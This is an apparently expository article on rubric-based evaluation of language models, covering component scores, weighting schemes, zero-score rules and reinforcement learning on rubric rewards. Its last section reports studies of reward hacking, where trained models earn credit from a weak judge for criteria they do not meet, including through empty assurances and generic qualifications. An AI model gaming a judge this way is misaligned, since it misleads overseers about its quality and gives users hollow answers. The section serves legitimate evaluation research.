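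The scoring rule also makes components hard to compare. As on MoReBench, an answer gets credit for avoiding the listed faults, so a blank answer scores higher on a component that gives faults more weight. Akyürek and colleagues expect faults to have more weight in accuracy than in supplemental insight, which makes the weak result for accuracy more convincing.

Comparisons between models on a single component avoid this problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't among the top four models overall but did remarkably well on following instructions. GPT-5 beat Grok 4 Fast by more than 10 per cent on procedural correctness in law. These components seem to measure partly separate abilities. On MoReBench, by contrast, the scores for identifying considerations and for logical process rose and fell almost exactly together.

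Web search didn't always improve answers. With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the harder finance tasks fell from 0.27 to 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 0.32 to 0.29, though o3 and Grok 4 Fast improved. Akyürek and colleagues, who ran this test only once, found that such losses came mainly from models relying too much on outside sources instead of giving a cohesive answer, which resembles the synthesis failures in research reports.

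In *EuroExec* (2026), a newer benchmark of executive decisions, models similarly did worst on reasoning and better on communication and localisation. The paper takes this as a sign that models are better at producing text than at "true intelligent reasoning". The scores alone can't establish that, because the reasoning criteria may be harder to meet.

### Three checks on an economics exam

In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct final answer and a worked solution. Each problem also has a second version, with an added passage that is irrelevant to the answer and the solution. Akimitsu presented both versions with and without a request for a complete explanation. Each model answered every problem five times under each of the four combinations, which produced 45,402 usable responses.

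The judge, Grok 4.3, had the worked solution. It marked the final answer and checked whether the response contained an explanation, whether the reasoning was equivalent to the worked solution, and whether the final answer followed from the reasoning. Akimitsu calls a response "coherent" if its answer follows from its reasoning, even if that reasoning is incorrect.

Suppose a baker sells 250 cakes a month at €10 each. Each cake costs €6 to make, and her rent is €500 a month. One more cake would add €4 to her profit, because the rent stays the same. A model might instead divide the rent by 250, add the resulting €2 to the cost of each cake and conclude that the extra profit is €2. That conclusion follows from the model's reasoning, but the reasoning wrongly treats rent as a cost of the extra cake.

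Many of the models' explanations had this fault. When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, 13,095 of 22,477 graded responses, or 58 per cent, contained one anyway. The judge marked 7,395 of these explanations correct (56 per cent) and 12,131 coherent (93 per cent). Even if every correct explanation was also coherent, that leaves

$$12{,}131 - 7{,}395 = 4{,}736$$

explanations that were coherent but wrong. They make up 36 per cent of all the explanations and 83 per cent of the 5,700 wrong ones. A grader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would have accepted at least that many.

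The models chose when to give these explanations, so they may not be typical. But the results were similar when the prompt requested one:

| Check | Original problem | With irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Reasoning correct | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Answer follows from reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

Reasoning scores are slightly lower than final-answer scores here because Akimitsu counts a response with no explanation as a failure on the reasoning check. Among responses to the original problems that included an explanation, 62 per cent (57.9 out of 93.2) explained the answer correctly, which is about the same as the rate of correct final answers. In pilot runs, GPT-5.5 often returned only a word or a number when asked to explain, although it had generated several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning. A strong model can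 therefore lose marks for not showing its reasoning, as it could for process transparency on PRBench.

The irrelevant passage is a useful test of the checks because it makes the reasoning worse without changing the problem. It lowered the share of correct reasoning by 12 percentage points. The share of responses that gave an explanation and the share of answers that followed from the explanation each fell by only about 1 point, which could be chance. A rubric with only those two checks would score the responses at about 90 per cent without the passage and 89 per cent with it, even though far fewer answers were correct with the passage.

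Rubrics for open questions often contain criteria of this kind. Criterion 9 in the example about the father's driving asks whether the answer "explains how the points it raises support its recommendation". An answer could meet this criterion by relying on the false premise that nobody over 80 can drive safely, so the grader also has to check whether an answer's premises are true.

That check is harder on an open question, where the judge has no worked solution like the one Grok had. The reasoning marks on the exam also depend almost entirely on one judge, Grok. A second model regraded a sample of responses and agreed with Grok 97.6 per cent of the time, but that figure covers only the final answers. If Grok marked coherence too generously, the gap between coherence and correctness would be smaller than it seems.

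### Which gaps recur

These components differ most in what an answer can get away with:

| Component | How an answer could pass without a good justification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Logical process (MoReBench) | by listing possible consequences | lowest average of five components |
| Synthesis (Sharma and colleagues) | by stating an overall trend without showing how the sources support it | large share of failures, together with implicit requirements |
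| Application of law (Akyürek and colleagues) | by stating the right outcome | named neither strongest nor weakest |
| Process transparency (Akyürek and colleagues) | by showing a formula without connecting it to the advice | among the weaker components |
| Coherence (Akimitsu) | by reasoning consistently from a mistake | 93% of unrequested explanations |
| Correct reasoning (Akimitsu) | by matching the worked solution in the judge's view but not in fact | 56% of unrequested explanations |

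The most consistent finding is that models present their answers well but are weaker on substance. They communicate well on *ResearchRubrics* and *EuroExec* and follow instructions well on PRBench. On the economics exam, their answers usually follow from their reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong. The size of any reasoning gap depends much more on how reasoning is defined. A component that rewards coherence will score the same explanations far higher than one that requires correct reasoning.

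Reasoning isn't always the weakest part of an answer. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models recognise a problem in professional work without being prompted to look for it, and this was their main difficulty. An answer that misses how the problem should be framed scores zero for the whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, at only 27.9 per cent. On the tasks they passed, 12 models had similarly high average scores, between 71.7 and 84.1 per cent.

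This differs from MoReBench, where models scored higher on identifying considerations than on logical process. One likely reason is that a moral dilemma already makes it clear that there is a difficult choice and supplies many of the relevant facts. The comparison within *KWBench* is also somewhat uneven, because each model's later scores cover only the tasks it passed, which were probably the easier ones for it. Those scores also include more than reasoning.

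### Results for newer models

Models tested in 2026 do well on some rubrics. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), which compares answers to 615 questions with instructors' case solutions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4 per cent, GPT-5.4 87.2 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 81.6. Far fewer answers satisfied a whole rubric. The models may lack a particular skill, such as connecting points into an argument, but the drop could also occur simply because an answer has to meet every criterion. If an answer has an independent 88.4 per cent chance of meeting each of ten criteria, its chance of meeting all ten is $0.884^{10}$, or about 29 per cent.

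*EverydayBench* (2026), a test of everyday digital work, makes it harder for a high score on one component to make up for a low score on another. A task passes only if its overall score is at least 85 per cent and no component scores below 3 out of 5. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 shared the highest pass rate, 54.55 per cent. Raising GPT-6 Sol's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its pass rate from 29.87 to 45.45 per cent. But the pass rate combines the quality of the reasons with everything else the task requires, so the increase doesn't show how much the reasons themselves improved.

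On the economics exam, models that reason by default answered 66.5 per cent of the original problems correctly, compared with 44.3 per cent for models with no reasoning mode. The irrelevant passage lowered those figures by 11.4 and 13.9 points, and the difference between these drops was too small to distinguish from chance. Across all 38 models, accuracy on the original problems was not correlated with the size of the drop. Even among the strongest models, the drop ranged from 2 to 23 points. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors.

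## How rubric components are weighted

Component scores show where a model is weak, but most benchmarks rank models by a total, and a component's influence on the total depends on its weight. The two answers to the daughter's question show how much this can matter. Answer A, the list, meets all eight coverage criteria and neither justification criterion. Answer B, the argument, meets four coverage criteria and both justification criteria. If each coverage criterion is worth $c$ points and each justification criterion $j$ points, their scores are

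$$S_A = \frac{8c}{8c+2j}, \qquad S_B = \frac{4c+2j}{8c+2j}$$

so answer B wins only if $j$ is more than twice $c$. With the original weights of 2 and 3, answer A wins by 0.73 to 0.64. Raising each justification criterion to 4 points ties the two answers at 0.67, and anything above 4 puts answer B ahead.

### Weights that people choose

The simplest scheme gives every criterion the same weight. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests how well twenty models analyse a military crisis before anyone plans a response. Each model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a brief, which a judge checks against 74 to 170 pass-or-fail items. The base score is the share of items the brief gets right.

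The benchmark also has a weighted score. Experts label each item, and the label determines the item's weight: +9 for critically important, +5 for important, +2 for slightly important, −5 for detrimental and −9 for critically detrimental. Other benchmarks use different weights. PRBench's run from −10 to 10, and TutorBench, a benchmark for AI tutors, allows only +5, +1 and −5.

The labels express a view about importance, but the numbers behind them decide close cases. This table applies several schemes to answers A and B, including Gunjal and colleagues' labels (essential, important and optional):

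| Weights for justification and coverage | Ratio | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Essential (1.0) and important (0.7) | 1.4 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Example rubric (3 and 2) | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Critically important (9) and important (5) | 1.8 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Essential (1.0) and optional (0.3) | 3.3 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| TutorBench's two positive weights (5 and 1) | 5.0 | 0.44 | 0.78 |

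If an expert rated the justification critically important and the coverage important, the list would still outscore the argument, because two coverage criteria at 5 points each outweigh one justification criterion at 9. On TutorBench's scale, the same ratings would put the argument well ahead. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues fixed their weights before grading, which prevents anyone from adjusting them to favour a model but doesn't make them the right weights.

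### Weights that a model computes

Two papers from October 2026 propose ways to set the weights automatically. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with equal weights using a question about the capital of France. A reply that names the wrong city but has a heading and a friendly closing scores higher than one that names Paris, because meeting those two minor criteria outweighs giving the correct answer.

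Their method has a model compare the criteria in pairs and say which of the two matters more for the user's question. The model sees each pair twice, in both orders, and a preference counts only if it gives the same reply both times. The preferred criterion should then have $\alpha$ times the weight of the other, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number above 1. If there is no consistent preference, the two should have equal weight. These ratios form a matrix $\mathbf{A}$, and the weights $\mathbf{w}$ are the solution of

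$$\mathbf{A}\mathbf{w} = \lambda_{\max}\mathbf{w}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue. If the model prefers one criterion to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, no set of weights can satisfy all three comparisons. When the matrix is too inconsistent, the model sees its earlier judgements and compares every pair again. The method keeps the new comparisons only if they are more consistent.

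Suppose the model rates both justification criteria as more important than every coverage criterion, and rates the criteria within each group as equally important. Each justification criterion then gets $\alpha$ times the weight of a coverage criterion, so answers A and B tie if $\alpha$ is 2, and answer B wins if $\alpha$ is higher. The winner therefore depends on $\alpha$, a technical setting unrelated to the daughter or her father.

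Yang and colleagues tested the weights on six collections of paired answers, with one answer in each pair labeled "better". The criteria and the judge's verdicts were the same for every method. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the answer labeled "better" got the higher score, with ties counting as half.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Numbers assigned directly by a model | Gunjal and colleagues' labels | Pairwise comparisons |
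|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 77.8 | 78.2 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 58.9 | 60.4 | 61.2 |
| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.0 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench (chat) | 74.0 | 73.1 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench (hard chat) | 80.5 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2 (precise instructions) | 72.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 | 76.2 |

Pairwise comparisons improved accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points over equal weights. With other judges, the gain on three of the benchmarks ranged from 0.3 to 4.6 points. Having a model assign numbers directly barely improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Simple labels achieved more than half of the pairwise method's gain on four of the six benchmarks with much less computation, since the pairwise method needs 90 comparisons for 10 criteria and 870 for 30. The table slightly overstates the pairwise method's gains because Yang and colleagues chose $\alpha$ and the limit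 on inconsistency separately for each benchmark, though they found that accuracy stayed stable for any $\alpha$ of at least 2. They warn that in specialised fields such as healthcare, the model may be unable to identify which criteria matter.

Pan and colleagues weight each criterion by how certain the judge is about it. The judge answers six differently worded versions of the same question, and the more its verdicts agree, the more certain it probably is. The method then compares these votes with the judge's votes on about 2,000 cases whose correct labels are known. The weight is roughly the share of those cases in which the judge's votes were at least as far from the correct label as the new votes are from unanimity. Unanimous votes therefore get full weight, and an even split gets very little if the judge is seldom badly wrong.

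Across three judges and five benchmarks, accuracy was 1.5 to 13.4 points higher than with equal weights. Some of that gain comes from the extra votes. In the case with the largest gain, taking the majority of six verdicts with equal weights added 5.7 points.

Weighting criteria by the judge's certainty risks undervaluing justification. Pan and colleagues point out that a judge can check format more reliably than the quality of content. If a judge is also less certain about whether reasons support a conclusion than about whether an answer mentions a fact, their method will give justification less weight. If the ten criteria for the daughter's question started with equal weights and uncertainty halved the weights of the two justification criteria, answer A's score would rise from 0.80 to 0.89 and answer B's would fall from 0.60 to 0.56. The total would depend less on unreliable verdicts, but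 also less on the quality of the reasoning.

On RubricBench, better weights hardly made up for missing criteria. Pan and colleagues' three judges were right on 78 to 80 per cent of pairs with human-written rubrics and equal weights, but on only 50 to 56 per cent with model-written rubrics. Weighting by certainty raised accuracy with the model-written rubrics by 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points, about a twentieth of the gap.

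### Nominal and effective weight

A criterion's nominal weight can differ greatly from its effective weight, which is the share of the variation in total scores it accounts for. If every answer meets a criterion, it adds the same number of points to each total and doesn't change the ranking, however large its nominal weight.

Suppose a criterion has weight $w$ and a share $p$ of answers pass it. The points it contributes then have a variance of $w^2p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the answers pass and zero when all or none do. If the criteria are independent, so that passing one tells us nothing about passing another, these variances add up. The effective weight of a component $G$ is then

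$$E_G = \frac{\sum_{k \in G} w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}{\sum_{k} w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k)}$$

In the example rubric, the justification criteria have 6 of the 22 points, a nominal weight of 27 per cent. If answers pass each coverage criterion 95 per cent of the time and each justification criterion 50 per cent of the time, coverage has a variance of 8 × 2² × 0.95 × 0.05 = 1.52. Justification has a variance of 2 × 3² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5, or 75 per cent of the total. Other pass rates give very different results:

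| Coverage pass rate | Justification pass rate | Nominal weight of justification | Effective weight of justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50% | 27% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% | 36% |
| 50% | 5% | 27% | 10% |

A component that nearly every model fails therefore has little effect on rankings. Suppose the models in a benchmark meet between 3 and 7 per cent of the justification criteria and between 40 and 60 per cent of the coverage criteria. If justification has 27 per cent of the weight and coverage has the rest, justification can separate two models by only about 1 point out of 100, while coverage can separate them by about 15. The results may show that all the models reason badly, even though the ranking depends almost entirely on coverage.

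The designer could compensate by raising the nominal weight. In the table's last row, each justification criterion would need about 5.6 points instead of 3 for an effective weight of 27 per cent. But pass rates change as models improve, so that adjustment would soon be out of date. Effective weight also matters only for comparisons. If the score is meant to measure how close an answer is to ideal, a component that every answer fails should lower every total.

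The same effect appears in student exams. Rao and Callison-Burch list estimated weights and pass rates for the chemistry questions they studied. One question asks how the law of multiple proportions supports the idea that matter consists of atoms. Under this law, when two elements form more than one compound, the masses of one that combine with a fixed mass of the other are in small whole-number ratios. Four criteria worth about 1 point each check whether students state the parts of the law, and 88 to 93 per cent of students met each one. Two criteria worth about 2 points each check the inference from whole-number ratios to indivisible units and from those units to atoms, and 81 and 68 per cent of students met them, respectively. The two inference criteria have half the nominal weight, but their effective weight under the formula is 81 per cent. The ranking of students on this question therefore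 depended mostly on their reasoning, because nearly all of them could state the law.

Real criteria aren't independent, though. Students who meet one criterion tend to meet others, which adds covariances to the variance of the total:

$$\operatorname{Var}(S) = \sum_k w_k^2\,p_k(1-p_k) + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j \operatorname{Cov}(s_i, s_j)$$

For the question about atoms, the variances of the individual criteria add up to 1.84. The students' totals had a standard deviation of 1.75, and therefore a variance of 3.06, so about 40 per cent of the variance arose because students who met one criterion tended to meet others. A component's effective weight is the covariance between its points and the total, divided by the variance of the total.

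Correlation between criteria can raise or lower the effective weight of justification. Correlation within components lowers it, because coverage's eight criteria form 28 pairs and justification's two form only one. If each pair within a component has a correlation of 0.2 and the components are independent, the effective weight of justification falls from 75 to 60 per cent in the table's first row and from 10 to 5 per cent in its last. If pairs from different components also have a correlation of 0.2, the figures become 57 and 13 per cent. Justification's weight rises in the last row because it includes part of the score differences that coverage would have produced anyway.

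When two components are almost perfectly correlated, their relative weights have little effect on a ranking based on both. On MoReBench, the models' scores for identifying considerations and for logical process had a correlation of 0.99, so giving logical process more weight in a total of just those two scores would barely change the models' order. Weights matter most when answers have to trade one component for another. For example, a model with a strict length limit may have to choose between mentioning four more points and explaining the four it already has, which is the difference between answers A and B.

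### How much the choice of weights matters

Changing the weights often has little effect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ranked their twenty models twice, once by weighted score and once by the plain share of correct items. The rank correlation between the two was 0.99, where 1 means identical orders, and only neighbouring models swapped places. Those swaps mean little because the margins of error were about 0.08 on scores that ran from 0.30 to 0.57.

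An ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a system at a time, points the same way. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and changed only the aggregation. In their baseline, a model rates the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, and these ratings are the weights. One alternative gives less weight to criteria that overlap with others. Another arranges the criteria in a tree and combines the scores branch by branch, and a third does both. These are the percentages of pairs that two judges ranked correctly:

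| Aggregation | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Importance ratings only | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| Less weight for overlapping criteria | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Tree | 72.6 | 71.3 |
| Tree and less weight for overlap | 72.5 | 71.3 |

No alternative improved accuracy by more than 0.3 points, and some reduced it by up to 1.7. Qian and colleagues conclude that a rubric's success depends more on how its criteria are designed than on how they are weighted. But their baseline already had importance weights, so they didn't test whether equal weights would do as well. Yang and colleagues did, and found that the same adjustment for overlap beat equal weights by 0.9 to 2.7 points on all six benchmarks. The two papers suggest that a reasonable set of weights is somewhat better than equal weights, and that refining them further helps little.

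Psychologists reached a similar conclusion about prediction in the 1970s. In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), Wainer argued that replacing the best weights in a prediction formula with equal ones usually reduces accuracy only slightly. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes reviewed cases in which equally weighted formulas predicted outcomes, such as students' later academic performance, better than experts' overall judgements did. He also argued that experts are much better at choosing which information to consider than at combining it. Pan and colleagues' results only partly fit this view. On RubricBench, human-written criteria improved accuracy far more than weighting by certainty did, but on ResearchQA, the average gains over the three judges were about 5 points from the criteria and 7 from the weights.

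The psychologists' results hold only if the predictors are on a common scale, so that each varies by the same amount, and it is clear whether more of each is better or worse. The best weights also can't be too unequal. If a formula has many independent predictors on a common scale, with best weights spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, the equally weighted sum has a correlation of about 0.96 with the best-weighted one.

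Rubrics usually meet the condition about direction but not the one about scale. A criterion that 95 per cent of answers pass has a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.5 for one that half of them pass, so equal nominal weights aren't equal in Wainer's sense. Putting the two on a common scale would give the easier criterion 2.3 times the weight of the harder one, and the weights would change with the set of answers. The best weights can also be very unequal. When a question asks for the capital of France, for example, including a heading can't make up for naming the wrong city.

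If the two sets of scores are normally distributed, even a correlation of 0.96 means that about one pair of answers in eleven will have a different winner. Many of these differences cancel out when a benchmark averages over hundreds of criteria and answers, which probably explains why *MA-Bench*'s ranking barely changes while Yang and colleagues' accuracy on single pairs improves by a few points. They don't cancel out if one model habitually writes lists and another writes arguments. Small errors in the weights could also matter more when training on rubric scores, because training compares single answers.

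### Heavy criteria and unreliable verdicts

A mistaken verdict changes the score more when the criterion has a larger weight. Four trained military planners graded a sample of items from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' benchmark, so the judge's verdicts can be compared with the experts' majority at each weight. The last column multiplies the size of the weight by the rate of disagreement to give the average number of points in dispute per verdict.

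| Label | Weight | Verdicts | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Points in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly important | +2 | 24 | 92% | 0.83 | 0.2 |
| Important | +5 | 47 | 85% | 0.65 | 0.8 |
| Critically important | +9 | 51 | 75% | 0.49 | 2.3 |
| Detrimental | −5 | 20 | 70% | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | 22 | 64% | 0.21 | 3.2 |

The judge agreed least with the experts on the items that affected the score most. A critically important item has 4.5 times the weight of a slightly important one but puts about 14 times as many points in dispute. The samples are small, and the planners often disagreed with one another (average kappa 0.43). The items about mistakes were also confusing to grade, because a "pass" meant that the brief contained the mistake. Still, the figures are a reason for designers to be careful about basing most of the score on a few difficult verdicts.

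The evidence is mixed on whether criteria about reasoning are especially unreliable. On research reports, Rao and Callison-Burch found that two judges disagreed on 27.9 per cent of verdicts about critical analysis but on only 14 to 15 per cent of those about enumeration and depth. This supports the idea that judges can check whether something is present more easily than they can assess an argument. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues found no such pattern. Their judge's kappa with the planners was 0.53 for facts stated in one document, 0.56 for points that combine several facts and 0.51 for conclusions that the model had to infer. This may be because their items state the inference that the judge should look for.

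Suppose the designer gives each of the two justification criteria 5 points. Answer B now beats answer A by 0.69 to 0.62. But if the judge wrongly fails answer B on one of these criteria, its score drops to 0.50 and it loses. Answer B would stay ahead after one such mistake only if each justification criterion were worth more than 8 points. Splitting the component into more criteria with smaller weights would reduce the damage from a single error, but a judge that misunderstands the argument is likely to get several criteria wrong at once.

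### When one failure sinks the score

A weighted sum lets an answer compensate for a serious failure by meeting enough other criteria, even if the failure carries a large penalty. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe a critically detrimental item as a mistake that partial credit must not offset. But in their own worked example, a brief that loses 9 points for such a mistake and meets three positive items worth 9, 5 and 2 points still scores (16 − 9)/16, or 0.44. A criterion would need more weight than all the others combined to prevent this.

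A designer can instead let one failed criterion set the whole score to zero. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, report scores with and without such a rule. They gave three research agents 70 management consulting tasks, with flaws such as inconsistent units hidden in many of the source documents. Each report went through about 15 pass-or-fail checks. A former consultant then rated it from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution and format. If $V$ is the percentage of checks passed and $\bar r$ is the average rating, the relaxed score is

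$$\text{relaxed} = 0.5\,V + 0.5 \cdot \frac{\bar r}{3} \cdot 100$$

The strict score equals the relaxed score unless any of the five ratings is 0, in which case it is 0. A report that passes every check and gets a 3 on everything except data integrity, where it gets a 0, has a relaxed score of 90 and a strict score of 0. A client who can't trust the report's figures may well find the strict score more useful.

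Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 50.2 under relaxed scoring and 38.5 under strict scoring, which reduced 29 of its 70 reports to zero. From these averages, the mean relaxed score of those 29 reports works out to about 28, compared with 66 for the others. The strict rule therefore mostly zeroed reports that already scored poorly, and drops as extreme as 90 to 0 must have been rare.

The rule had different effects on the three agents:

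| Agent | Reports set to zero | Strict score | Average of the remaining reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 deep research | 10.0% | 61.4 | 68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep research | 30.0% | 52.6 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.4% | 38.5 | 66 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows that among reports that didn't fail outright, Gemini's were the best. OpenAI's agent led overall because it failed outright much less often. A manager might prefer Gemini if they read every report and can discard the worthless ones, or OpenAI's agent if they have to rely on each report.

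Asthana and colleagues also report that four other ways of weighting the checks relative to the ratings changed each agent's average by less than a point. This would be more evidence that weights matter little, but they say in the same sentence that the order of the agents stayed Claude, Gemini, o3, which is the reverse of the order in their main results. The reported effect of the weights needs verifying before anyone relies on it.

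Stricter rules can also make a benchmark less informative. Asthana and colleagues accept a report only if it has no zero, an average rating of at least 2.5 and at least 80 per cent of its checks passed. Under these rules, the acceptance rate was 15.7 per cent for OpenAI's agent and 12.9 per cent for each of the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

For the daughter's question, a rule that gives a score of zero to any answer that fails both justification criteria would leave answer B at 0.64 and reduce answer A to 0. That seems harsh, since answer A is a list that correctly mentions the law and the alternatives to driving. If the rule instead required answers to pass both criteria, and the judge wrongly failed sound answers on each criterion 10 per cent of the time, 19 per cent of sound answers would get 0, assuming the errors were independent. If only 5 per cent of answers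 passed, nearly all would get 0 and the score could hardly rank them. Such a rule works best for a criterion that most answers meet, that a judge can check reliably, and that makes the rest of the answer worthless if it isn't met, such as telling a bleeding patient to get emergency help.

A cap on the score is a milder option. If an answer that fails both justification criteria can score at most 0.5, answer A gets 0.5 and still loses to answer B, but it keeps some credit for its coverage. The designer could also publish the component scores next to the total. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted the mistakes in each brief separately and found that GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, although its weighted score was the fifth highest.

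## What happens when models are trained on rubric scores

A rubric score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that score well. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same question, often 8 or 16, and the judge grades each one against the rubric. If answer $i$ scores $R_i$, its advantage is

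$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all the answers to that question. The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Eventually the model writes high-scoring answers without seeing a rubric.

Suppose the group contains only the two answers to the daughter's question, the list (A) and the argument (B). Their scores of 0.73 and 0.64 give advantages of +1 and −1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a lead of 0.09 gives the same advantages as a lead of 0.9 would. A rubric that slightly favours lists can therefore push the model towards writing lists on every question.

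Reward hacking means raising a score without improving the quality it was meant to measure, or while making that quality worse. With rubrics, this can happen because the judge credits an answer for criteria it doesn't meet. It can also happen when the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important, in which case a better judge doesn't solve the problem.

### Credit for unmet criteria

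*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured the two failures separately. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which was not used in training, graded the model's answers at regular checkpoints. The panel used the same criteria and weights as the training judge, so any gap between their scores came from different verdicts on whether the answers met the criteria.

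At each checkpoint, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

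By the end of the runs with the weak judge, most of the newly earned credit was false. Using a larger model didn't help. When the researchers repeated the medical run with versions of the model with two and four times as many parameters, the rate of false credit again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

The false credit eventually hurt real progress. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the stronger judge finished at 0.316. The weak judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end, so they did not show the decline.

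GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of the 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. In 33 per cent of cases, the judge gave credit for one part of a criterion that required two. In 18 per cent, it inferred a claim that the answer never made. In 17 per cent, the answer made the main claim but lacked a rationale, contrast or qualification that the criterion required. For example, a judge credited an answer for making a recommendation, although the criterion also required it to explain why the recommendation was necessary.

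In that last type, the judge fails to check the justification. The figures don't show whether judges make more mistakes on reasons than on facts, because we don't know how many criteria required a reason. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the stronger one, but the mix of types was nearly the same, so better judges seem to make the same kinds of mistake less often.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training that doesn't need a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare how probable it finds those answers with and without the rubric:

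$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

The average is taken over tokens, which are words or parts of words. As the model learns to write such answers unprompted, $\Delta$ rises towards zero. In all four runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. But $\Delta$ measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric leaves out.

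On the medical questions, the panel scored the untrained model's answers at 0.75 when the model had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. A low rubric score may therefore mainly reflect a model's failure to predict which points the rubric rewards. This fits Zhu and Lazar's argument that models have more knowledge than their answers to moral dilemmas show.

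### Empty assurances

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) examines cases where the required content is missing altogether. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met. Fan and Yoon call this "vacuous credit" and find that empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications can all earn it.

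They tested how much the judges' verdicts depended on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a particular criterion and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything that met the criterion but kept the generic statements. The other deleted generic statements and kept the required content. This is how often the judges still gave credit:

| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
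|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The required content mattered, but much less than it should have. Some of the remaining credit may have been legitimate, because GPT-5.5 may not always have deleted everything relevant.

Vacuous credit is the clearest example of how text can pass for a justification without being one. In the daughter's case, a bare assertion that safety has to come first could earn vacuous credit on criterion 10. The deletion test covered required information and actions in general, so it doesn't show how often judges accept such an assertion as a reason.

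Even one such mistake can reverse the direction of training. With 5 points for each justification criterion, answer B scores 0.69 and answer A scores 0.62. If the judge wrongly credits answer A with one of the justification criteria, its score rises to 21/26, or 0.81. In a group of two, its advantage changes from −1 to +1, so training reinforces the list.

MetaRubric, the training method that Fan and Yoon propose, requires more evidence before it gives credit. The judge gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the answer and the permitted evidence support that judgement. The criterion then earns only the lowest of the three:

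$$\rho_k = \min(u_k^{\text{satisfied}},\ u_k^{\text{contained}},\ u_k^{\text{supported}})$$

An empty assurance should score low on whether it contains the required explanation, even if the judge's overall assessment is favorable. This check can therefore keep empty assurances from earning credit on a justification criterion, but only if the rubric has one. The same judge gives all three scores, so an assurance that wrongly gets a high score on one may get high scores on all of them.

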